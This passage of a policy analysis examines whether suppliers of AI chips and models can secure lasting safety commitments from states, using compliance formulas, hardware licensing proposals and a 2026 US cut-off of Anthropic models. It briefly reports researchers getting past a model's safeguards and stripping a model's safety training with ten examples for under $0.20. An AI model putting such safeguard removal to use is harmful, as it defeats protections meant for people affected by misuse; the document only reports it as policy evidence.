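Suppose a state promised a testing institute and a law on reporting AI incidents in return for chips, and now has all the chips it needs. The institute is the closest equivalent to the offices that handled EU law. Once the state has hired evaluators, bought computers and developed test procedures, testing one more model costs little. The supplier could help by paying for the institute's first few years and lending staff from its own institute, much as the EU did.

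A finance ministry could make the institute ineffective without repealing any law. If it freezes salaries, the best evaluators will leave for AI companies, and outsiders may find it hard to tell that the remaining tests are poor. The institute's skills also go out of date quickly, because tests written for this year's models may miss what next year's can do. If the institute relies on foreign developers for early access to their models, those developers could make it useless by withdrawing that access.

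Training and regular published comparisons between states might also teach officials to take pride in a good safety record. The EU was better placed to encourage this than a chip supplier is, because candidates spent years under scrutiny and wanted to belong to the organisation judging them, while a state that buys chips may see the supplier only as a seller. Pride would fade if officials saw the supplier's own companies ignoring the same standards, or if a new government did not care what the supplier thought.

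The reporting law would depend more on veto players. It would be safest in a state with a coalition government, a second chamber and independent courts, especially if parliament appointed the regulator for a fixed term. Where one party or ruler controls all of these, the law lasts only as long as that party or ruler wants it. The EU met this problem in Hungary and Poland. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier note that large parliamentary majorities there gave governments the opportunity to limit liberal democracy.

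But strong veto players could also prevent the state from updating the law. Suppose the law covers models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year. After four years, a developer could match a model trained with 10<sup>25</sup> operations using only about 1.2 × 10<sup>23</sup>, far below the threshold. A coalition partner who had protected the law from repeal could then block an amendment to cover the newer model.

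Parliament could avoid this by letting the regulator change the threshold without a new law, but then a hostile government could appoint a regulator who raises it until the law covers nobody. A better design might let the regulator lower the threshold on its own but require a vote in parliament to raise it, so that veto players could block weakening as well as repeal. The regulator would still need the skill and the will to lower the threshold.

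Companies could protect the standard too. An insurer might refuse to cover AI developers without a recognised safety audit, and would have its own reasons to keep requiring one after the government lost interest. A data-centre operator that had built secure facilities might oppose repeal because cheaper competitors could then win its customers. Repeal would save the operator little if most of the money had gone into walls and locks, but the operator may welcome it if it has to pay for guards and staff checks every year. Insurers may also drop the audit if they see few claims or if foreign rivals offer cover without one.

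Auditors and operators who make money from a standard may also resist a better one. An auditor that has taught its staff to check training compute has little reason to welcome a switch to testing what models can do, even if compute has become a poor measure of how dangerous a model is.

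## The view that access should stay conditional for good

The EU depends on lock-in because it gave up its main source of leverage at accession. A supplier of frontier AI can keep its leverage by selling chips a year at a time, hosting its models on its own computers, and renewing trade terms only after an inspection, so the recipient always has something to lose.

People who favour permanent conditions can accept the external incentives model. If governments comply only while they benefit from doing so, the supplier can try to make sure they always benefit. The EU has moved partly in this direction by attaching conditions to money it pays its members. In practice, compliance would last for as long as the supplier has something the state wants. Strictly, this would not be durable compliance, which has to survive the loss of leverage.

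### Control, diffusion and leverage

Drawing on dozens of interviews with officials, companies and researchers, Winter-Levy (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) grouped opinion on American AI exports around three strategies: control, diffusion and leverage. Supporters of control would keep the best chips and model weights within a small group of close allies. They tend to expect enormous advances within a few years and worry that a host government could steal a model from a data centre on its territory or seize the site. Supporters of diffusion would sell widely and quickly, before Chinese firms win the customers. They often expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, and doubt that restrictions can hold it back for long. Supporters of leverage would also sell, but only in return for concessions negotiated country by country.

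Only leverage gives a state outside the group of allies a reason to accept conditions. Under control, it would get nothing even if it complied, so p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>0</sub> in the earlier formula would both be close to 0. Under diffusion, it would get the chips even if it didn't comply, so both would be close to 1. The gap between them would be tiny either way. A government can still mix the strategies. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) described the Biden administration's rule as an attempt to balance control over the technology, promotion of American products, and leverage for deals with individual countries.

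Supporters of leverage disagree about what to ask for. Winter-Levy describes a proposal by the researchers Lennart Heim and Cullen O'Keefe to limit the conditions on export licences to AI safety and security. A buyer might have to report AI incidents, protect model weights from theft, set up a safety institute, make data centres verify their customers' identities, and keep a register of its chips. Others would use chip exports to obtain UN votes, military bases or reduced ties with Huawei. Each extra demand makes compliance more burdensome, so a supplier that uses its leverage to obtain military bases has less left for safety.

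Bargaining country by country is also slow, and Washington may misjudge what its chips are worth. It could give away a strategic technology for too little in return, or ask for so much that the buyer turns to China.

### Certifying states

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) make the most developed proposal for permanent conditions in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. They propose an International AI Organization that would certify states, rather than companies, for meeting agreed safety standards. It would check whether a state had written the standards into law and could reliably enforce them. They suggest an assessment like that of the Financial Action Task Force, the international body against money laundering, which judges countries on eleven practical outcomes.

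Participating states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains included AI from a state without a certificate, and they could also refuse to sell that state specialised chips. Civil aviation already works somewhat like this. Countries have to keep meeting international safety standards for as long as their airlines fly to the United States. The US Federal Aviation Administration checks whether they do, and it can bar a country's airlines if the country falls short.

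To earn a certificate, a state might also have to write these trade bans into its own law. Governments in international agreements often prefer to leave punishing a violator to others. With the bans already in law, punishment would follow by default, and governments would have to act together to prevent it. Under the EU's Article 7, by contrast, a single friendly government can block the penalty.

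Trager and colleagues admit that such an agreement would be harder to launch, and that if a key state left, others could follow, which would weaken or end it. The scheme would probably work best on states that the others can do without. If the organisation withdrew the United States' certificate, the remaining members would have to stop buying American AI products, and they might prefer to change the standard. The threat of withdrawal is therefore weakest against the countries that develop the most dangerous models.

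There is some evidence that trade penalties help. Trager and colleagues cite a study by Steven Hoffman and others, which found that treaties were much more likely to achieve their aims if they had a trade component. This may be partly because governments accept trade penalties more readily in treaties they already intend to keep.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, applies the same idea to chips alone. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a state could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI. Belfield would begin with a registry of uniquely numbered chips, add random audits and on-chip security features, and only then tie imports to the agency's safety rules. Governments could likewise let a developer accumulate enough chips for a frontier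 model only if it accepted oversight. Belfield notes that the case for these controls would weaken if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, made large concentrations of chips less important. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) had raised the possibility that states might have to join a governance organisation to get AI technology or computing power.

Scholefield and colleagues' Conditional AI Safety Treaty, described earlier, places its condition on developing a model, not on access to one. Permission to continue would never be final, because public evaluators would test each large model at intervals during its development. Scholefield and colleagues consider trade and a share in AI's benefits the most promising incentives for states to join. But they say the treaty needs both the United States and China, and access to American chips is no incentive for the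 United States, which already controls them.

### Building the conditions into the chips

A supplier could also attach conditions to the hardware. In rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, proposes that firms in riskier destinations should be able to buy only 200 advanced chips a year without a licence, or 1,700 if the chips have certified security features. The Commerce Department could revoke the certificate if a feature turned out not to work, and exporters would have to report regularly. Burga proposed these limits as an amendment to the Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule, which is no longer in force, but a later rule could use the same design.

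CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security in Washington, describes three such features:

- Location verification measures how quickly a chip answers a signal from a server at a known place. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,500 kilometres away.
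- Bandwidth limits allow fast communication only among a set number of chips. The owner can use them for ordinary work but cannot easily combine thousands to train a frontier model.
- Offline licensing gives a chip permission to perform a certain amount of work. When it has used up that amount, it slows down or stops until the owner gets a new licence.

Offline licensing matters most here because it would let a supplier disable chips it has already delivered. If a state dismantled its testing institute, its chips would stop working a few months later. But the licensing mechanism would have to withstand an owner with physical possession of the chips, plenty of money and perhaps an intelligence service. CNAS says existing mechanisms would need considerable strengthening to defeat such an attacker.

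The buyer must also trust the chip. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, imagine AI chips with an added processor that can prove to outsiders how a chip has been used or guarantee how it will be used. States could check that a data centre was following agreed safety rules without seeing its secrets. If two rival blocs did not trust each other's designs, each could make its own guarantee processor, and the device would lock whenever the two processors gave different results. Aarne and Petrie advise against letting one bloc make the processors that control the other's chips, because the maker could hide a flaw in the licensing mechanism and use it to restrict those chips unexpectedly.

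These features vary in how much they help with safety. Location checks are mainly meant to prevent chips from being diverted, and don't show whether anyone tested the model trained on the chip. Bandwidth limits and the more ambitious guarantees could restrict dangerous training directly, but no chip feature can be used to check whether a government's testing institute is competent or whether companies report their accidents.

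### The bargain repeated every year

When access is never final, a government must choose each year whether to keep the rule or save the cost and risk losing access. The formula here is again only an illustration, with invented numbers.

Access is worth V a year to the state, and the best alternative is worth V<sub>2</sub>. Complying costs c a year. If the state breaks the rule, the supplier catches it with probability q in any year and then ends its access for good. As before, d is the share of a benefit's value that remains after a year's delay.

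By breaking the rule for one year, the state saves c. If the supplier catches it, the state loses V − c − V<sub>2</sub> in every later year, and that whole stream of losses is worth d(V − c − V<sub>2</sub>) / (1 − d) today. The state therefore complies if

c ≤ q × d(V − c − V<sub>2</sub>) / (1 − d)

Moving every c to the left side gives the highest yearly cost that the threat can sustain:

c ≤ d × q × (V − V<sub>2</sub>) / (1 − d × (1 − q))

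If d is 0.9, q is 0.5, V is 10 and V<sub>2</sub> is 6, the limit is about 3.3. The state will therefore keep a safety rule that costs it 2 a year but drop one that costs 4.

If a rival supplier improves its offer and V<sub>2</sub> rises to 9, the limit falls to about 0.8. If V<sub>2</sub> stays at 6, the limit is about 1.9 when the chance of catching a breach is only 0.1, and it rises only to 3.6 when detection is certain. So once a supplier has a fair chance of catching breaches, it gains little from more inspections and much more from being hard to replace.

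The formula also shows that a supplier's other demands leave less room for safety measures. Since c includes everything the supplier demands, political concessions that add 2 to c would leave only about 1.3 for safety.

Permanent exclusion may be hard to carry out because the supplier loses a customer. If the state expects to regain access after one year, the limit drops from 3.3 to about 1.2. A supplier that always restores access quickly can therefore enforce only rules that place little burden on the state.

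A state is easier to keep compliant when it faces a large loss rarely than when it faces one constantly. Suppose a state normally loses 1 a year by complying, and the supplier then asks it to halt its leading company's main project, which would mean a loss of 8 that year. Refusing would give the state a one-half chance of losing a future worth 27, an expected loss of 13.5, so it would agree to the pause. But the government may believe that the halted model would end its need for the supplier. V<sub>2</sub> would then be close to V, so the threat would fail when it mattered most.

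Aarne and Petrie modelled agreements enforced through chips in more detail and concluded that these could be stable under reasonable assumptions. They acknowledge that their model treats actions and outcomes as all-or-nothing. The simple formula has the same fault. A government can cut its institute's budget by a tenth each year, and the supplier may never see a cut large enough to justify ending access.

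### How much can the supplier withhold after delivery?

The formula assumes that losing access hurts the state the year after the supplier catches it breaking the safety rules, but that depends on what the supplier has already handed over.

| Kind of access | What the supplier can do after a breach | When the state feels it | What the state keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Switch off the model | At once | Work already done with the model |
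| Ordinary chips | Refuse new chips, parts and support | Over several years | Ageing but working chips |
| Chips with offline licences | Refuse the next licence | When the current licence runs out | Hardware that is of little use unless the state breaks the lock |
| Model weights | Refuse the next model | When the old model falls too far behind | A working copy for good |

Hosted access lets the supplier respond most quickly, as the June 2026 cut-off showed. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* argues that the most advanced American systems should be available only in this revocable form. Suddenly losing access would do the most harm where hospitals, banks and ministries had built their work around the model. But the supplier sees only how customers use its own model, not whether the state tests other models or enforces its incident-reporting law, so q may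 remain low for the commitments that matter.

Estimates of how long a chip stays useful vary widely. Tully (2026), in *The hidden menace behind Big Tech’s AI arms race*, reported that a partner at the investment firm Research Affiliates warned the hardware could be worthless in as little as three years. Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* puts the useful life at one to three years, while companies spread the cost over five or six in their accounts. According to the National Law Review, Nvidia defends spreading it over four to six years, and the investor Michael Burry thinks two or three is more realistic.

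Part of this disagreement is about whether a chip still counts as useful when it can run models but is no longer suited to training them. David Bader, a professor of data science quoted in *How long can Big Tech's AI bet really last?* (2025), estimates that a chip can be used for training for 18 to 24 months and for running finished models for another five years. The experts in CNN's *The big wrinkle in the multitrillion-dollar AI buildout* (2025) estimated 18 months to three years for training large language models, followed by several years of lighter work. Older chips also still seem to be worth running. Blockworks' *The useful lives of machines* cites an analysis in which Azeem Azhar found that AI computing outside China brought in $25 billion in the first quarter of 2026, against $21 billion in depreciation. A state cut off from new chips would therefore probably be struggling to train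 competitive models within two or three years, but it could run existing ones for much longer.

Some chips would also break. Bader says about 9% fail each year. If the state could neither repair nor replace them, it would have about 75% left after three years and 62% after five.

A state would lose more by standing still while others grew. Suppose that in September 2024 it had a cluster equal to 100,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of computing power, and never received another chip. That would have matched the largest AI data centre in the world at the time, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. The record reached 200,000 in February 2025 and 300,000 that June, and has doubled about every seven months. At that pace, the cluster's size as a share of the record after t months is

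2<sup>−t/7</sup>

This is about 30% after one year, 9% after two and 3% after three. With the failures included, it would be about 2% after three years.

To keep its share of the world's AI compute, a state has to buy far more chips than it needs to replace old ones. The world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, so a 1% share was about 150,000. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled during 2025. If it tripled again, a state would have to buy another 300,000 within a year to keep its 1%. A supplier's leverage therefore comes much more from the state's demand for additional chips than from its need to replace worn-out ones.

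The threat to refuse a sale is also more believable when chips are scarce, because the supplier could sell the refused shipment to someone else and lose almost nothing. CNAS (2026) found in May that chip production was becoming the tightest limit on how fast AI companies could expand. This advantage would shrink if production caught up with demand, or if a rival began exporting in quantity. So far the rival's own sites are comparatively small. Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

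Delay weakens the threat, however. If a state's existing chips protect it from any loss for k years, the limit in the formula is multiplied by d<sup>k</sup>. With three years of protection, the limit falls from 3.3 to about 2.4. A government that expects to lose office soon might have a discount factor of 0.7, which lowers the limit to about 0.7. Such a government can dismantle the testing institute and leave its successor to deal with the shortage of chips.

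The ageing of chips also gives the supplier little hold over a state that does not care about the frontier, because an old cluster can become more dangerous even as it falls behind. If better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, as in the earlier example, then after three years the cluster could produce a model that would have needed 27 times as many chips at the start.

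Suppliers keep the least leverage when they hand over model weights, because the recipient has a working copy and can also undo its safety training. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites researchers who removed a model's safety training with only ten examples, for less than $0.20. They used a hosted model that customers could modify, so hosted access is safer only if the supplier also controls such changes. After handing over weights, a supplier can withhold only the next model. Missing the next model is a serious loss for the recipient if models are improving quickly, but not for a state that wanted the old model for one particular purpose.

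Anyone who has a model's weights still needs chips to run them, so Gomes wants governments to put safeguards in the hardware and let the weights circulate widely. This might restore some leverage over large users, but it would do much less about small models, which people can already run on ordinary computers.

### A reward that never becomes secure

The main objection to permanent conditions is that they remove the reward that made EU conditionality powerful. Macedonia changed its name and Croatia helped pursue a general to gain lasting membership in the Union. A state whose access always stays conditional receives nothing comparable. However well it behaves, it must pass another inspection the next year, and the supplier may by then demand more.

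Insecure access could also discourage a state from building the institutions that make compliance last. Suppose, as before, that access is worth 10 a year and the alternative 6, and that compliance costs 2 a year. The state then gains 2 a year over its alternative. If it expects to keep access for as long as it complies, these gains are worth 20 today, and it would accept reforms that cost up to 20 at the start. If it thinks there is a 20% chance each year of losing access for reasons unrelated to its conduct, the gains are worth only about 7. It would still comply with rules that cost little, but it would not undertake an expensive reform of its regulators. It would also have good reason to spend money on other suppliers, which would raise V<sub>2</sub> and weaken the threat further.

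American officials seem to know that buyers want AI infrastructure of their own. In NYU DRI's *The AI Race Will Be Won in the Market*, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, promises partner countries that American companies can build them independent AI infrastructure: "They build it; it’s yours." Chips that stop working without a fresh American licence would be hard to reconcile with that promise. Buyers may also take offence at being ranked. One person in the industry told Winter-Levy that country-by-country limits on chips could become a "trustometer", a public measure of how far Washington trusts each government.

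Defenders can reply that a reward can be secure even if it is conditional. Countries invest heavily in airlines whose right to fly abroad depends on continuing to meet safety standards, because the standards are known and the countries expect the airlines to keep flying if they meet them. In the example, the damage comes from the 20% chance of losing access despite good behaviour. A supplier could reduce that chance while keeping the conditions permanent by publishing its rules, giving notice before changing them, and beginning with small penalties. CNAS sees offline licensing as a way to control chips that is "consistent and predictable to the end user". Aarne and Petrie consider agreements in which the chips follow rules that can be updated, with a consensus of approvers as a protection against abuse.

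Frequent small rewards are also easier to trust than one large, distant reward. Turkey and North Macedonia waited many years for membership and had good reason to doubt it would ever come. A state that complies this year in return for chips next year soon learns whether the supplier keeps its word, and it has risked little if the supplier does not.

The reply is convincing for rules that are easy to follow, because following them takes little faith in the future. For demanding reforms, it works only if the supplier can bind itself, but a government can usually rewrite its own export rules. An outside certifier, such as the one Trager and colleagues propose, would make the promise more believable, but the supplier would then give up the freedom to use its chips for other bargains. In late 2024, Winter-Levy expected the incoming Trump administration to want that freedom and thought it more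 likely to trade chips for economic and diplomatic concessions than for AI safety.

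## The view that access is too unreliable and too replaceable to secure safety

Permanent conditions influence a state only if it expects to keep access if it complies and to suffer if it doesn't. Sceptics doubt that a state will expect either. A state that complies may still lose access because of a dispute that doesn't involve it, so it has little reason to take on lasting burdens. And if another supplier offers something nearly as good, losing access is a mild punishment.

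Unreliability and replaceability make each other worse. In the earlier example of access renewed every year, the threat of losing access could sustain a safety rule that cost the state up to 3.3 a year. With a 20% chance each year of losing access whatever the state does, that limit falls to about 2.3. If a rival supplier also improves its offer from 6 to 9, it falls to about 0.6. The state would keep a testing institute that costs 2 a year if access were only unreliable, but not if the rival's offer also improved.

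### The June 2026 cut-off

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general release, while Mythos 5, which has fewer, went only to a small group of trusted partners for defending computer systems. The US government then learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. At 5.21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received an order barring all foreign nationals from both models (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*).

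Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect at once and the company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Froman, in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, called the result a de facto ban because Americans lost a model that the order still allowed them to use. Stanciuc (2026), in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*, reports that the order was by several accounts the first export control on particular AI models rather than chips.

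Anthropic disputed the danger. In its own tests, several less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same software weaknesses that Fable 5 had found according to Amazon's report. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. Although it disputed the danger, it trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks a larger number of harmless programming requests.

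On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still in talks with the government about when its other Mythos partners, including foreign ones, could regain access.

Along with the news that the controls had ended, Anthropic published four commitments to the US government:

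- **Testing before release.** Government evaluators get early access to any model that materially advances abilities relevant to national security, and to its safeguards. Anthropic's technical staff will work alongside them.
- **Reporting.** Anthropic will quickly investigate significant misuse or failures of its safeguards, tell the government, and share the new safeguards for testing. The government will also see its reports on threats before publication.
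- **Joint research.** The company will set up teams to work on the government's priorities and provide computing power for official tests.
- **A common standard.** It will work with officials and other developers towards voluntary rules on security and evaluation.

The announcement contains no deadlines and no promise of public progress reports. Early testing and private warnings to officials also produce little public evidence, so an outsider would struggle to tell whether Anthropic has kept its commitments. Even if it has, the cut-off may not be the reason, because the commitments partly continue testing that the company and the government had begun nearly two years earlier.

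The cut-off seems to have worked quickly as pressure on a company. In 18 days the government got a stronger filter and a set of promises. But foreign governments and customers had no condition to meet. They had not caused the problem and could do nothing to solve it. In terms of the external incentives model, their chance of access was the same whether they behaved well or badly.

Fortune (2026) suggested that the order may have been less about foreign use than about Anthropic itself, noting that President Trump had called the company "out-of-control" and "Radical Left". Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described the settlement as a fragile truce. A foreign customer could not have escaped the risk by switching to another American developer, because Washington also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to Sobhan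 (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

Part of the trouble was that nobody had agreed how serious a failure of safeguards must be before a government steps in. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others have begun drafting a severity scale that would rate a failure by how much it adds to what an attacker can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps, how easily someone could use it, and how hard it is to discover. If governments adopted it, customers could better predict when they might lose access to a model, but they would still be exposed to a government that wanted to punish the developer for something else.

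### How allies and companies responded

The order applied equally to allies, including Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy and Japan, according to *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (The News International, 2026). *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* (Stan, 2026) reports that Keir Starmer's government asked for a British exemption and was told there was "zero chance" of one. If one of Washington's closest allies could not get an exemption, a state that had merely passed an AI safety law could hardly expect one.

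The European Commission warned that the controls should not be discriminatory, according to Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026). Even the EU's cybersecurity agency lost access. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) reported that the EU had to negotiate with the White House to get the models back because the company could not restore access by itself.

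Many Europeans concluded that they needed AI of their own. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) reported calls for AI sovereignty from European companies, campaigners, and politicians as far apart as Gabriel Attal and Jordan Bardella in France and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands. Three days after the order, the French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) warned that cutting foreigners off from digital services was becoming normal, and proposed ways to make Europe more independent. Martindale's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* (2026) reported that European and Canadian leaders worried American rules could suddenly halt their projects.

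Others responded by seeking closer ties with Washington. At a G7 lunch on 17 June, five days after the order, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind proposed an American-led alliance to set rules for AI. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* that Canada supported the idea but the leaders made no binding agreement. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* described the allied response as mixed.

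These reactions support the sceptics only in part, because politicians can call for sovereignty without committing the billions needed to build a frontier model. Money and contracts moving to other suppliers would be better evidence. The News International reported one such change, that French and German intelligence agencies were now working with European AI companies.

### Kazakhstan joins both sides

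On 25 June 2026, while the cut-off was still in force, Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, the non-binding American-led group for securing AI supply chains. Kazakhstan's minister for AI, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed the declaration in Washington, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative* (2026). On 16 July, Kazakhstan was also among the 29 founders of China's rival body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, as The Astana Times reported in *Experts* (2026).

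In August Reuters obtained a draft letter in which the US State Department warned governments against doing this. The letter told the 35 signatories of an American statement on AI cooperation that they could not combine Pax Silica with membership of groups "whose expectations conflict with our own". Reuters could not establish when Washington would send it, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US to warn partners they cannot join AI coalition* (2026). The draft did not name China, but Kazakhstan was the only country known to have joined both groups, and Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* that its double membership had prompted the letter.

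By 9 November the State Department had still not sent it, according to an opinion article in The Astana Times, *Kazakhstan Turns Its Dual AI Partnerships Into Regional Security Agenda* (2026). Kazakhstan had made no public comment and kept working with both the United States and China. It built its national language model, AlemLLM, with the Chinese company 01.AI, and it bought OpenAI licences for teachers across the country. According to the article, Kazakhstan helps Washington promote its preferred AI rules and gives Beijing's new organisation another member.

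The case shows how a second supplier weakens a threat. Washington wanted an exclusive commitment, Kazakhstan did not give one, and other governments could see that it faced no visible consequences, at least until November. But joining either group required little of Kazakhstan, so the case does not show what it would do if both sides demanded more. Kazakhstan also joined Pax Silica thirteen days after Washington had cut off every foreign user of Anthropic's best models, so unreliable supply does not stop a government from accepting conditions that demand little.

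Safety had almost no part in the dispute. The draft letter was a request for loyalty, which a government could satisfy by leaving the Chinese organisation, without testing any models. Making countries choose sides may also push those that choose China beyond the reach of any American safety condition.

### How good are the alternatives?

The best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are Chinese and trail the leading American systems by some months. They had made rapid gains on closed American models by August, according to the Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Kimi K2.7's performance in Anthropic's tests suggests the gap has already closed on some tasks. But those tests covered only the weaknesses described in Amazon's report, and Anthropic considers Mythos 5 better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws. A ministry that wants to summarise documents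 can therefore replace an American model much more easily than a cybersecurity agency can.

A weaker model can be the better choice if nobody can switch it off. Suppose a hosted American model is worth 10 a year to a hospital system and a downloaded Chinese one is worth 8. If there is a 20% chance each year that the American model suddenly becomes unavailable, and the disruption costs 15, its expected value is 10 − 0.2 × 15 = 7, which is less than the Chinese model's 8.

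It could do better still by using the American model and keeping the Chinese one ready. If the backup reduced the loss from a disruption from 15 to 3, the American model would be worth 9.4, minus the cost of maintaining the backup. This would help the hospitals but weaken the supplier's leverage, because customers with a backup have less to fear from a threat to cut them off over a broken safety promise. Each cut-off for an unrelated reason gives more customers a reason to arrange a backup.

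Chinese supply has its own risks. The Times of Central Asia reports, in *Kazakhstan’s Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026) and its other coverage of the letter, that President Xi Jinping has promoted open-weight models as a more accessible choice for countries that cannot afford or easily obtain the leading closed ones, but that Beijing is also considering limits on overseas access to some of China's best models. Under such limits, users abroad would keep the weights they had already downloaded but could not get the next model, so the free alternative would fall further behind each month.

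Chips are much harder to replace. In 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the world's AI computing power in large clusters and China about 15%, according to Epoch AI figures that Gomes cites. Huawei is gaining ground in China, but it must meet huge domestic demand before it can supply many foreign buyers. A state might manage with Huawei's spare chips if it only wants to run existing models, but it would probably still need American designs to train a frontier model.

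Governments can also build computing capacity at home, but few have made much progress. Gomes cites a 2024 study that found commercial cloud centres in only 39 countries, of which 30 offered the chips used for AI. Kazakhstan has launched a national supercomputer, set up an AI ministry and passed Central Asia's first AI law, yet its core technology still comes from abroad. Its data centre plans also depend on electricity and water, according to the headline of *Kazakhstan’s Data Center Ambitions Come Down to Power and Water* (The Astana Times, 2026).

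A state with a national data centre can keep running downloaded models if it loses hosted access. If it bought the machines abroad, however, the seller can still refuse to supply more. For the next few years, then, the sceptics' claim that access is replaceable seems strong for everyday uses of models, weaker for the most advanced security work, and weakest for the chips needed to train a frontier model.

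### The argument for open diffusion

If restrictions mainly drive users elsewhere, suppliers might do better to let models spread and make them safer in other ways. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues for this approach. Most countries cannot train a frontier model, so unless they can use open weights, they must send their data to a foreign provider or go without frontier AI. If suppliers restrict access and offer no supervised alternative, Gomes expects some users to turn to smugglers, hidden local systems or providers outside Western regulation. Regulators would then know less than before about how people use AI.

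Gomes compares three policies by how much AI use each would leave visible to overseers. Restriction alone would hide the most. Adding subsidised access to monitored cloud services would keep more use auditable, though people determined to avoid oversight would still go elsewhere. Gomes prefers the third policy, open weights with safeguards in the hardware, overseen by an international body somewhat like the nuclear inspectorate.

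There is modest evidence that restrictions displace demand. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At roughly $30,000 a chip, that is about 5,000 chips, a small fraction of the 200,000 in the largest data centre of early 2025. Other networks may have gone undetected, but this case does not show that controls merely reroute most of the trade. Gomes also cites a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that their staff used forbidden AI tools, but employees ignoring office rules is weak evidence of how governments respond to export controls.

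Falling costs strengthen this argument. The price of running a model as capable as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. A supplier cannot attach conditions to something that people can get free and run cheaply. But this applies only to abilities that have already spread. The newest and most dangerous abilities may be easier to restrict during the months before an open model catches up.

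Open diffusion also has a serious drawback, which Gomes acknowledges, because anyone with the weights can cheaply remove the safeguards. Hardware checks might catch some misuse, but millions of existing chips lack them. Until most chips have them, releasing weights gives up one form of control before its replacement is ready. It also ends conditional access to those weights.

### Why a lead of a few months may still matter

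In cybersecurity, having a model a few months ahead of others can decide who finds a weakness first. Sceptics tend to treat a model that is a few months behind as nearly as good, which may be true for most office work. But if an attacker has a model that can discover a flaw in a bank's software and the bank does not, the bank may learn of the flaw only from the attack. Early access to Mythos 5 was valuable to Anthropic's partners because they could look for such flaws before others had an equally good tool.

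New models also renew the lead. A state that relies on models six months behind the frontier does not catch up after six months, because the frontier has moved by then. It remains exposed to anyone with newer models for as long as the gap lasts. The supplier therefore has something valuable to offer every year, even though each advantage soon disappears.

This gives suppliers leverage over states that take their defences seriously. But the same abilities give the supplier's government the strongest reasons to cut access without warning. The June order was about a model's ability to help hackers, and it locked out Europe's cybersecurity agency along with everyone else. So the access for which a state would accept the most demanding conditions is among the least dependable. A supplier could ease this problem by guaranteeing that certain public agencies keep access during an emergency, unless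 they themselves have broken the rules.

### When the supplier needs something too

A state can also make its access more dependable by supplying something the other side needs. Kazakhstan mined about 40% of the world's uranium in 2025 and provided 28% of the uranium delivered to American civilian reactors, second only to Canada, according to The Times of Central Asia. Its other minerals also matter to the United States, because China has used its control of critical minerals as leverage in trade disputes. If the United States arbitrarily cut Kazakhstan off, it would put some of these supplies at risk, which may be one reason the letter went unused.

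But mutual dependence raises a state's chance of keeping access whether or not it complies. If Kazakhstan promised to test AI models and then stopped, Washington would still have the same reasons to protect its supply of Kazakh uranium.

The earlier invented numbers show what this trade-off might look like. Without mutual dependence, the state has a 20% chance each year of losing access for unrelated reasons, and a 50% chance of losing it if it breaks a rule. Suppose dependence cuts these chances to 2% and 10%. If the state complies, its gains from access are worth about 17 today instead of 7, so it would accept a much more expensive reform at the start. But the most that the threat of losing access can keep it paying each year falls from about 2.3 to 1.7. If running a good testing institute properly costs 2 a year, the state might therefore build one and then neglect it.

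Mutual dependence suits commitments that are expensive to set up but cheap to maintain, such as secure buildings for storing model weights. For commitments that stay expensive, the supplier would need penalties it was willing to use. Delaying a tenth of a chip shipment, under rules both sides had accepted in advance, would endanger the uranium trade much less than ending access altogether. Pax Silica is a non-binding declaration, so in its present form it gives neither side an agreed penalty to apply.

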